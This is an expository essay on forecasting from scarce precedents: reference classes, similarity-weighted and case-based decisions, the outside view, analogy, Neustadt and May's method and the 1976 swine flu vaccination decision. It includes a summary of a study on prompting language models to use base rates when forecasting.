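If an insurer insists that everyone in the class be identical to the applicant, the class is empty, and everyone the insurer then lets in differs from her somehow. The same trade applies to runs, and it is possible to put numbers on it. Let r be the true rate in a class, n the number of cases in it, and b the gap between r and the true rate for payment companies. If the runs are independent, the expected squared error from using the observed frequency as the estimate is

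b² + r(1 − r)/n.

The term b² measures the error from using cases that don't match, and r(1 − r)/n measures the error from having few of them. The table below gives the square root of their sum, which is roughly the typical error. The figures are based on assumed true rates of 40 and 15 percent in the wider classes.

| True rate for payment companies | Error using 2 runs | Error using 15 runs | Error using 200 runs |
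|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 28 points | 24 points | 6 points |
| 50 percent | 35 points | 16 points | 35 points |
| 90 percent | 21 points | 52 points | 75 points |

Each class is the best choice in one row and a poor one in another. The minister cannot tell which row applies to her without knowing the rate her staff are trying to estimate.

The two payment company runs are weak evidence about which class is comparable. Excluding the 15 closest runs from the 200 leaves 185, of which 24, or 13 percent, needed a guarantee. If payment companies were like those firms, two in a row would need help less than 2 percent of the time, which counts against the widest class. Among the 13 other uninsured firms, 4 needed help, or 31 percent. At that rate, two in a row would need help about 9 percent of the time, which is unusual but hardly decisive.

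Instead of settling on one class, the staff could average the three forecasts, which gives 0.44. This is less neutral than it sounds, because it counts the payment companies three times, once in each class. The average also depends on which classes someone chose to list. If someone adds a fourth class, such as all runs since 1950, with a rate close to that of all financial firms, the average drops to about 0.37 even though nobody has learned anything about payment companies.

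Similarity weighting avoids the double counting by giving each past run its own weight. In the version that Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler study, the forecast is

Σ sᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ sᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if run i needed a guarantee and 0 if it didn't, and sᵢ is how similar that run is to the present one. Statisticians have used averages of this kind since the 1950s. *Second Order Induction* notes that psychologists arrived at a very similar formula when they modeled how people sort objects into categories.

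Suppose the staff give each payment-company run a weight of 1, each of the other uninsured firms 0.5 and each of the rest 0.1. The weighted record is then 6.4 guarantees in 27 cases, and adding Laplace's two imaginary cases gives a forecast of 0.26. If they cut the lower weights to 0.1 and 0.01, the forecast rises to 0.51. Under the first set of weights, the 185 distant runs together count as 18.5 cases, against 2 for the payment companies. An adviser that gives a small weight to "everything else" may not notice how much that choice determines the forecast.

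The staff could also report the whole range, from 15 to 75 percent, and say which runs produce each end. How useful this is depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missing guarantee does three times as much harm as an unnecessary one, as with the umbrella, the minister should act when the chance that the company needs one is above 25 percent, so the classes lead to different decisions. If a missing guarantee does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. All three classes give a chance above that, so she doesn't need to settle which one is right.

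### Choosing an action by its past results

Economists have also worked out a way to choose from past cases without estimating probabilities at all. In the model that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, put forward, a case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. When the decision maker faces a new problem p, the value of an act is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

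where the sum covers every past case in which someone chose that act. Here s(p, q) is the similarity between the problems and u(r) is the value of the result. A result is worth zero if it just meets the decision maker's aspiration level, the outcome that would leave her neither pleased nor disappointed.

Suppose the minister gives the two earlier runs similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and regards both guarantees as modest successes worth 1 each. Guaranteeing balances then scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Nobody has tried waiting, so it gets the default value of zero and she chooses the guarantee. But if she thinks both guarantees cost too much and values each at −1, the score is −1.4 and she waits. Either way, her decision depends entirely on how satisfied she is with the only policy anyone has tried, and she has learned nothing about what happens when the state waits.

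The formula also adds results up instead of averaging them, which favors the customary response. An act that governments have tried ten times with barely acceptable results can outscore one that worked very well once.

In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) themselves found the default of zero implausible. Someone who once owned a house in a neighborhood will use that experience when she considers another house there that she has never lived in. They extended similarity to pairs of problem and act, so that driving on the left in New York can resemble driving on the right in London. In the same way, the minister could judge waiting by the bank runs in which a government waited. That would be a clear improvement, but she would have to decide how much those bank runs resemble hers.

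Gilboa and his co-authors later built a model that combines past cases with theories. *Black Swans Upend Logic*, a popular account of that work from the business school HEC Paris, recommends theories when data is plentiful and describes analogies as essential in a crisis, citing governments that used the lessons of the Great Depression in 2008. It is reasonable to give less weight to a theory that has just failed. But any analogy to an unprecedented event is likely to be loose, so an adviser who relies more on analogies at such times is probably relying on weak ones.

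### Where the similarity weights come from

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) ask this question. One possible source of an answer is the decision maker herself. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's procedure, she imagines different outcomes for her past cases and says which act she would prefer given each imagined history. If her answers meet certain conditions, a single similarity function fits them, apart from differences that don't affect her choices. The main condition is that if she prefers one act to another under each of two histories, she must also prefer it when their results are combined. The procedure makes her similarity weights consistent, but they remain her opinions. For example, a minister could meet every condition while wrongly believing that payment companies are just like banks.

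The other source is data. The conditions don't single out one similarity function, so Gilboa, Schmeidler and Lieberman, in *Empirical Similarity*, propose estimating it from past observations, roughly by finding weights under which past cases predict one another well. With 200 runs, the staff could learn how much a firm's size or type of funding matters, but not how much being a payment company matters, because the two runs involving payment companies ended the same way and predict each other perfectly. The weights that fit those two best would give all other runs zero weight and imply that a guarantee is certain to be necessary.

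The right standard of similarity also depends on the number of cases. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk*, a 2010 article on the same theory, finds that similarity weighting can make people overvalue low probabilities and undervalue high ones. This bias persists as cases accumulate unless the standard becomes stricter. Partial pooling tightens the standard automatically, because it relies less on other groups' cases as a group's own cases accumulate.

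In a run, other people's judgments of similarity matter too. In *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2023) model situations in which people use precedents to predict an outcome that depends on what they all do. A customer deciding whether to withdraw has to guess what other customers will do. They may leave their money in if they all think of the last payment company, which repaid everyone, but run if they all think of a bank that failed. So the minister may learn more by asking which past episodes customers are talking about than which ones an economist would consider most similar.

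### The outside view

An outside view is a forecast that starts from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the current one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for it in the 1970s. They found that people planning a project underestimate how long it will take and how much it will cost because they concentrate on its particular steps, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. They advised planners to find out how similar projects had gone.

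Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and the consultancy COWI turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the British transport department adopted in 2004. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

The procedure's first practical use was on a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. Consultants at Ove Arup compared it with past projects and concluded that the city would need £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. They warned that even this was probably too low, because the uplifts they used applied to projects at a later stage of planning. The line opened three years late, in 2014, at a cost equal to £628 million in 2004 prices, so the outside view had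 corrected less than a third of the planners' underestimate.

Forecasting tournaments provide stronger evidence. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers who received less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparison classes, had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered several other techniques, and the researchers could not tell which ones helped. Even so, an improvement that large from so little training suggests the outside view is a sensible place to start when there are plenty of similar cases, though it is much weaker evidence that the outside view helps when there are only two.

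The main criticism is that people choose the reference class that suits them. Forecasters call the resulting argument reference class tennis. An author estimating how long her psychology textbook will take can look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks, and an optimist will look for whichever authors finished soonest. According to HEC Paris, a columnist at the financial weekly *Barron's* responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by reassuring readers that share prices had been resilient after the fall of France, Pearl Harbor, the Kennedy assassination and the Gulf War. A more pessimistic columnist could have chosen the oil embargo of 1973, after which shares fell for about a year.

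Courts have faced the same problem. In 1991, officers caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin through New York's JFK Airport. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on them. Prosecutors offered figures for the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Lawyers and philosophers have argued ever since about whether those smugglers were the right comparison. One reason for doubt is that they had all been caught, whereas Shonubi had got through seven times.

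An outside view is worth little if the forecaster saw the outcomes before choosing the reference class. As with near misses, the minister's staff should define the class before looking at the outcomes. This doesn't make the inside view better, since people can choose convenient details as easily as convenient classes.

### Telling a language model to start from base rates

A decision aid built on a language model can follow this advice if someone puts it in the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing so makes forecasts more accurate. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions came from ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test, and their answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training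 data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations on it.

The "Base Rate First" prompt told the model to work out how often similar events had happened and then adjust for the details of the case. The "Multiple Reference Classes" prompt told it to think of several classes, estimate a probability for each and combine them according to how informative each one was.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
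|---|---|---|
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | −0.019 (significant) |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 (significant) |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Recall how one similar past event unfolded | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 (significant) | +0.025 (significant) |

Lower scores are better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and a forecaster who always answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Base Rate First improved scores by about 5 percent, close to the bottom of the range for trained humans, but it is not clear that the improvement was real. It was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, which treated every forecast as independent, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for all the forecasts being about the same 100 questions and coming from the same four models.

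The harm from the Bayesian prompt was much clearer. It told the model to start with a prior and update it on each piece of information. The forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the plain request, and were less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. An official might well trust such an answer more than the plain one because it shows a prior, a series of updates and a firm conclusion.

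In a second experiment, the researchers added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, some of which combined the more promising instructions. None of the prompts reliably improved accuracy. Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning scored the same as the plain request.

These models are two years old and far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effects may have changed. The questions were also unlike the minister's. One was whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on December 15 than on December 8, which has decades of comparable weeks. The study therefore tested whether models forecast better when told to use base rates, but mostly on questions with many past cases. For the run on the payment company, a model following the Multiple Reference Classes prompt might well find all three of the staff's classes. It would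 still have to weight each class by how informative it is, and depending on the weights it could report anything from 15 to 75 percent.

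## When is a comparison with a single past case a good argument?

Officials in a crisis often compare the present with one episode they remember instead of using statistics. Hal Brands and Jeremi Suri (History & Policy, 2016) think policymakers probably apply history this way most often. Such comparisons also persuade people. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) cites a study in which appeals to a historical analogy shifted public support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent.

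The minister's deputy might tell her that this is a repeat of the first payment-company run, so the company will need a guarantee. He hasn't chosen a reference class, so he doesn't have to decide between 15 percent and 75 percent. But his argument depends on an assumption about why the first run ended as it did, which people who argue this way seldom state.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the deputy's argument is:

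1. In the first run, customers could empty their accounts by phone, they had no deposit insurance, and a rumor of losses had frightened them.
2. The first run needed a guarantee.
3. The present run has the same features.
4. So the present run will probably need a guarantee.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth could be false. If the first run began on a Tuesday, we could use the same form of argument to conclude that this one probably did too. The deputy's version sounds better only because most people believe its missing premise, that uninsured customers and phone withdrawals have something to do with how a run ends.

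Philosophers have tried to judge analogies by counting resemblances. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90 percent chance that they will agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody can say how many properties a thing has, since "customers use an app" could count as one property or be split into five. It adds that the known properties are not a random sample, because people who favor a comparison will list the similarities and their opponents will list the differences. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for judging analogies, or even a plausible candidate.

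The deputy could add the premise that every run with these features needs a guarantee. His conclusion would then follow from that rule and the facts of the present run, so the first run would no longer matter. Aristotle analyzed such arguments this way. In his example, the war between Thebes and its neighbor Phocis was an evil, so war between neighbors is an evil, so Athens should not fight its neighbor Thebes. The weak step is generalizing from one war to all wars between neighbors.

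In the 1980s, the computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed using a determination rule, which states that certain features determine the outcome but not what that outcome is. The old case is still useful because it supplies the outcome. For example, if a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history determine its price, then one sale is enough to know the price of every car that matches on all six. If a short list of features determined whether a payment company needs a guarantee, one earlier run that matched on all of them would be enough for the minister to decide.

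It is hard to know whether the list of relevant features is complete. Medical researchers don't know every feature that matters, which is partly why they test drugs on animals. The minister's staff know less about runs than those researchers know about mice, so their list is more likely to be missing something.

### What has to connect the features to the outcome

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable features, and those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the old case. The new case must also not be known to lack anything essential to how the old one worked. Physicists once learned a great deal about heat by treating it as a fluid, but they later found that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change. Hesse thought this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

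Her conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians often reason by analogy about things that have no observable features or causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, such as color and a crooked path. Metal points attracted the electricity, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning and proposed an experiment to find out. His guess was reasonable even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve resemblances and the attraction to metal points.

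Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of science, keeps the core of Hesse's account and loosens the rest. He requires that the shared features be clearly connected to the outcome in the old case, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation, and that no known difference would break that connection in the new case. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Bartha would test this guess by checking whether anything the proof for rectangles relies on is missing in three dimensions, rather than by judging how much boxes look like rectangles.

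A bank run has no proof to work through, so the deputy would have to explain how phone withdrawals and a lack of insurance led to the first guarantee, and then check whether each step could happen again. The Strategist similarly argues that anyone who compares a present-day negotiation with Munich is claiming, among other things, that nuclear weapons make no important difference.

Bartha claims only that an analogy that passes his test makes a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate. He doesn't try to say how probable the hypothesis is. A good comparison with the first run would therefore justify drafting a guarantee and checking whether the company needs one, but not telling the minister that the chance is 90 percent.

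Norton doubts that any general test for good analogies can work, because he thinks each one rests on a particular fact that is true of both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. He inferred that the moon has mountains, because peaks on Earth also catch the sun before the ground around them does. The inference works because light and shadow behave alike in both places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in many cases the shared fact is what people are trying to discover. The minister is in that position, and she would do better with Bartha's conditions, which her staff can at least use to decide what to look for.

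### Surface and structure

In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer owed damages to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Part of the reason was that the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman could examine the crane and knew about its faults. The judges cared about who could have discovered the danger, even though a lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

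Psychologists call the resemblance between lifts and cranes a surface similarity, and the pattern of relations that the lift shares with the bottle a structural similarity. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) quotes the mathematician George Polya, who called two systems analogous if "they agree in clearly definable relations of their respective parts". Under Gentner's 1983 theory, an analogy is better when the matching relations are connected to one another. For example, a cash shortage delays payments, and the delays frighten more customers into withdrawing. By that standard, a bank with marble counters that ran out of cash in 1931 could be a closer match for the minister's company than another app that kept every customer's money in cash.

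A close match between two cases can also mislead. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles the bitterly cold Mars of today more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Anyone using an analogy has to know whether a shared feature helps to produce the outcome or works against it.

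People often fail to notice that a case they remember has the same structure as a new problem. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose ray can destroy a tumor but, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some students had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending his army in small groups along many roads. About one student in ten solved the puzzle without the story, and about three in ten after reading it. Once the researchers suggested using the story, about three quarters succeeded. Many students could therefore apply the analogy but hadn't thought of it.

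Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus later had people read a set of stories, then return after about a week to read new ones and say which old stories they were reminded of. People mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects, even when the plots differed. But when they compared stories side by side, they rated pairs with a shared plot as better matches. This suggests that the first case to come to mind tends to be a poor choice, and that people will often recognize this if someone shows them a better one.

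The bias may be weaker outside the laboratory. When Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people to invent their own analogies for a government's budget deficit, most of the analogies had little surface resemblance to public finance. Officials in a crisis may have less freedom to choose their analogies. The Strategist observes that a few familiar analogies are used most of the time, and that few people who cite them know the history in detail. A decision aid that searches for documents with similar wording could also favor surface resemblance, and return other payment companies before the bank of 1931.

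### What close study of one case can add

The staff still need to find out how the first run worked. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) distinguishes between using a rare event to estimate a probability and using it to make sense of something unusual. The staff can do the latter with this run, because its records may list a hundred thousand withdrawals, each with a time and an amount.

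March and colleagues discuss two strategies for organizations in this position. One is to experience the event more richly. For the minister, that would mean collecting more detail and asking the company's cashiers and customers, as well as the treasury, for their versions of what happened. The other is to simulate experience by working out how things could have gone differently.

Tracing the steps of the first run is part of the first strategy. Suppose the deputy believes that the company ran short of cash and then delayed payments, and that the delays turned a rumor into a panic. If he is right, withdrawals should have jumped after the first late payment. If they had already peaked by then, his account is wrong, however well it fits the outcome.

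It is harder to work out what would have happened without the guarantee, but the records can help. Suppose the first guarantee covered each customer only up to a limit. If the guarantee stopped the run, customers below the limit should have slowed their withdrawals while those above it kept withdrawing. If both groups slowed together, the run might have been ending anyway. But the larger customers might also have expected the state to cover them eventually, so this test narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question.

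In *Learning from History*, Raff and Scranton (2017) write that the historian's task is to explain why events took one course and not another. To do that, historians must find out what people at the time could have done and what they could imagine doing. Raff and Scranton warn against tracing a success backward as though it had been inevitable, and recommend starting from the problem people faced and working toward the outcome. For the first run, the staff would start on the morning of the panic and ask whether officials considered lending to the company or finding a buyer.

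Near misses are another source, but people tend to draw the wrong lesson from them. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, summarizes the same researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, where good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, where luck did. These are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. If a payment company holds 10 percent of balances in cash and pays out 9 percent of balances in a day, its managers can call that good planning, even if withdrawals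 stopped only because a public holiday began.

Engineers have gone further with near misses on the road. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that adding real and simulated near misses to crash data improved the safety of driverless cars by up to 90 percent. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes simulating crashes that almost happened and checking that the simulations are statistically realistic. Both approaches can rely on the physics of moving cars and on plenty of ordinary traffic for comparison. The minister's staff have no equivalent for simulating a run.

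A serious objection to all this is that a clever analyst can fit a story to any single case. Brands and Suri give the example of the Clinton administration, which in the early 1990s could have learned from 1914 either that great powers should stay out of Balkan conflicts or that they should intervene early, before those conflicts spread. Intelligent people argued for each lesson. March and colleagues accept that their methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, and point out that organizations also need their members to agree on what happened. A ministry could easily settle on the account of the first run that everyone finds comfortable.

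The best protection is to test each story's predictions against evidence that nobody used to construct it. Before opening the hourly records, the staff could write down what the records should show if the guarantee stopped the run, and what they should show if the run was already ending. Raff and Scranton add that a good historian has to account for all the surviving evidence, including the parts that don't support her account. These rules will eliminate some stories but may leave more than one. Even a true account of the first run might not apply to the third, so the staff still have to compare the two runs.

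### Neustadt and May's method

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published a procedure for making such comparisons in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They had noticed that officials tended to start by asking what to do, relying on an analogy that nobody had examined. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), the staff first sort what they believe about the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When someone offers an analogy, they list its similarities to the present case and its differences from it. May advised further discussion if they couldn't find at least three of each.

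Neustadt and May suggested asking what new evidence would change a presumption. They called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked it during the swine flu deliberations of 1976. They also suggested asking people to put odds on what they expect, since a colleague who calls an outcome "likely" may mean anything from 55 to 95 percent.

The minister's staff might begin like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
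|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a tenth of customers' balances in cash and the rest in bonds | How quickly it can turn the bonds into cash | Neither earlier run would have stopped without a guarantee |
| Customers withdrew 6 percent of balances yesterday | Whether the rumor of losses is true | Customers will behave as they did in the first run |

The similarities to the first run are easy to list: the app, the lack of insurance, the rumor and the small cash reserve. After a few phone calls, the staff also find three differences. The present company has three times as many customers, its customers are younger, and an agreement with the central bank lets it borrow against its bonds within an hour, up to 60 percent of customers' balances.

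The lists don't yet show which entries matter. To work that out, the staff need a causal account. Suppose the records of the first run support the deputy's account. That company also held a tenth of balances in cash, its bonds took two days to sell, and customers tried to withdraw a quarter of all balances in that time. It had to delay payments, and the delays spread the panic. Let c be the share of balances that a company can pay out within two days, and w the share that customers try to withdraw in that time. A company runs short if w is greater than c. In the first run, w was 0.25 and c was 0.10.

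Having three times as many customers doesn't invalidate the comparison. Both w and c are shares, so a company three times the size has three times the cash and, if its customers are equally frightened, three times the withdrawals. A larger pile of bonds might take longer to sell, but that would lower c and make a shortage more likely, which would strengthen the deputy's argument.

The agreement with the central bank defeats the analogy, despite all four similarities. The agreement raises c from 0.10 to 0.70, so a run as severe as the first would leave the company with cash to spare. The first company needed a guarantee because it couldn't pay, and this one could. To keep the analogy, the deputy would have to explain why customers would now try to withdraw more than 70 percent of balances in two days, and the first run gives him no reason to think they would.

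The run won't necessarily stop by itself. If the rumor is true and the bonds are worth much less than the company owes, the central bank may refuse to lend and customers will be right to leave. The minister has one less reason to offer a guarantee, but that isn't a reason to refuse one. Her staff should now find out whether the losses are real, which they had listed as "unclear" from the start.

Donato's main evidence that the method works is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers discussed several precedents and dropped the weaker ones, such as the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. They took seriously the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. The advisers were careful with analogies, and the crisis ended without a war.

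This is weak evidence for the method. The book came out 24 years after the crisis, and Neustadt and May knew how the crisis had ended when they picked it as a success. Kennedy also consulted many experts and kept revising his assumptions, and either of these could have mattered more than the analogies. Donato himself says it would be simplistic to credit the use of history with defusing the crisis. Recommending the method because of this crisis means arguing from a single case in which it is doubtful that careful analogies produced the good outcome.

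A fair test of Neustadt and May's procedure would teach it to some teams and not to others, then compare how well the teams forecast crises whose outcomes were unknown to them. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments came close to this, but they didn't test that procedure.

Knowing more history is not enough either. Donato urges officials to learn a lot of it, but Neustadt and May had noticed that President Truman, who read plenty of history, mostly used it to narrow a discussion to a few "necessary" options. George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state, had read little history but was better at getting his advisers to look for new options.

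The method is still worth using because it takes only an hour or two and can reveal a question that a phone call will answer. Its weakest part is May's minimum of three likenesses and three differences, because trivial entries would satisfy it. Without the records of the first run, the customers' ages and the central bank's promise to lend would have been two entries on the same list.

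## Do governments learn too much from the last crisis?

Before Neustadt wrote *Thinking in Time* with May, he studied the American government's 1976 decision to vaccinate the whole country against an influenza pandemic that never came. The officials had a handful of earlier pandemics to reason from, and everybody was thinking of the worst one. They made several different mistakes with history, and only some of them were overfitting, so people are partly right when they tell the story, as they often do, as a warning against learning too much from the past.

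### What counts as overfitting

A forecasting rule overfits if it matches past cases better than some rival rule does, but does worse on new cases from the same process. On the minister's two runs, the forecast that such runs always need a guarantee has a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecast of 75 percent scores 0.06. Suppose that 60 percent of such runs need a guarantee. On future runs, the first forecast will then average 0.40 and the second 0.26, so the first looked better only because the two past runs happened to end the same way.

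Overfitting to the last crisis means treating accidental features of a recent episode as if they would recur. For example, if a finance minister announced a deposit guarantee on evening television and the bank run stopped the next morning, the ministry may add a rule to its crisis manual that guarantees should be announced that way.

A lesson can also fail because the world has changed. Many victims of the 1918 influenza pandemic died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics. Someone who applies the 1918 death rate to a later outbreak is relying on a real pattern that no longer holds. Studying more old pandemics would help an official who has overfitted to one, but it wouldn't correct this mistake.

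Nor is it always a mistake to give recent events extra weight. Suppose that some quantity drifts from year to year, and that each year's figure measures it with random error. The best forecast then moves toward each new figure by a fixed fraction K of the gap between them, where

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

and q is the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, the latest figure gets 62 percent of the weight. If the drift's standard deviation is a tenth of the error's, the latest figure gets about 10 percent. A government that rewrites its plans after every crisis could therefore be right, if crises are changing fast. With one crisis every few decades, it has almost no way of finding out how fast they are changing.

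Finally, an official may settle on a policy and then look for a precedent to sell it. In that case the precedent didn't mislead him, and better history wouldn't have improved the decision. This is hard to tell apart from honest overfitting without private records from before he made up his mind.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers began falling ill at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base with about 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, gives the fullest account of what followed. One sick recruit refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior army doctor that the base had an influenza epidemic. The doctor disagreed and sent samples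 to a laboratory, which found influenza. Most of the identified cases were the usual strain, but on February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal infectious disease agency, identified four as swine flu, including the case of the recruit who died.

Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was passing from person to person. Only 13 had become ill. Investigators looked for it in the rest of New Jersey, at other army bases and abroad, and found no other outbreak.

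The virus worried them because they believed a close relative of it had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them young adults. Almost nobody under 50 would have antibodies against the virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the strain then circulating, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. They had observed this twice, in 1957 and 1968.

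Many of them also thought that a pandemic was nearly due. The day after the CDC identified the virus, the New York Times printed an article by the influenza researcher Edwin Kilbourne, who pointed out that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, exactly eleven years apart. This striking pattern consisted of only two equal gaps. If new strains had appeared at random, with a one in eleven chance each year, two gaps in a row would have been equal about one time in 21. Epidemic researchers look at many possible patterns, so somebody was quite likely to find one by chance.

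One of the three dates was also wrong. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC laboratory that identified the Fort Dix virus, explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that scientists had classified the strain of the 1940s as a new subtype before they could reliably tell a complete change in the virus from a gradual one. The change turned out to be gradual. Without that strain, the known pandemics began in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, with gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years. The next pandemic to strike all age groups came 41 years later, in 2009. The eleven-year cycle is the clearest case of overfitting in the affair. Kilbourne had admitted in the article that his reading was perhaps simplistic, and in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) he stated that pandemics did not come at regular intervals.

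The belief that a pandemic follows every new strain was weak for a different reason. The record may have included every new strain that caused a pandemic and hardly any that didn't. If a new strain infected a few hundred people and died out, probably nobody noticed. American doctors did not isolate swine flu from a human until 1974. A list of runs on payment companies would have the same flaw if it left out those that ended within an afternoon.

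When the CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on March 10, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, as they later told Neustadt and Fineberg, but they didn't compare figures. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, summed up the consensus that the new strain was spreading between people, that every earlier new strain had led to a pandemic, and that for once there was time to make a vaccine first. The advisers agreed that companies should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but they didn't settle whether to give it if no more cases appeared.

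David Sencer, the director of the CDC, spent the next few days writing a nine-page memorandum for his superiors. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. He also called for an immediate decision, because manufacturers grow the vaccine in fertilized eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters.

On March 15, Sencer and James Dickson, a senior health official, took the proposal to the health secretary, David Mathews. Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, and Dickson answered, "Unknown." Dickson recalled that he could tell from Mathews's face that the decision was effectively made. Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, which was enough to justify acting. He said no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only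 2 or 5 percent.

The same day, Mathews wrote to the president's budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg point out how far this was from the advisers' views. Some advisers may have had in mind a 2 percent chance that the virus would spread and a separate 2 percent chance that it would be severe, or one chance in 2,500 of both. Within five days of their meeting, Mathews was presenting that outcome as certain. The estimate of a million deaths seems to come from doubling the 1918 toll because the population had doubled, without allowing for antibiotics. The answer "unknown" was also misleading, because the advisers had a range in mind that Mathews never heard.

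President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on March 24 he gathered a group at the White House that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anybody who wanted to raise doubts in private, but nobody came. Ford announced the program that afternoon. One of the experts told Neustadt and Fineberg that he later regretted keeping quiet.

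The 1976 swine flu vaccination program went badly from the start. Trials over the spring showed that children would need two doses, and there wasn't enough vaccine for that. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress agreed to take on the liability only in August, after a mysterious illness, which turned out not to be influenza, had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia.

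Vaccinations began on October 1, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by mid-December. In late November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and the government suspended the program on December 16. Early estimates put vaccinated people's risk of the syndrome at eleven times that of unvaccinated people, though this meant only about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every two million. Swine flu had not returned, apart from a few isolated cases, mostly in people who had been near pigs.

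### Alexander's question

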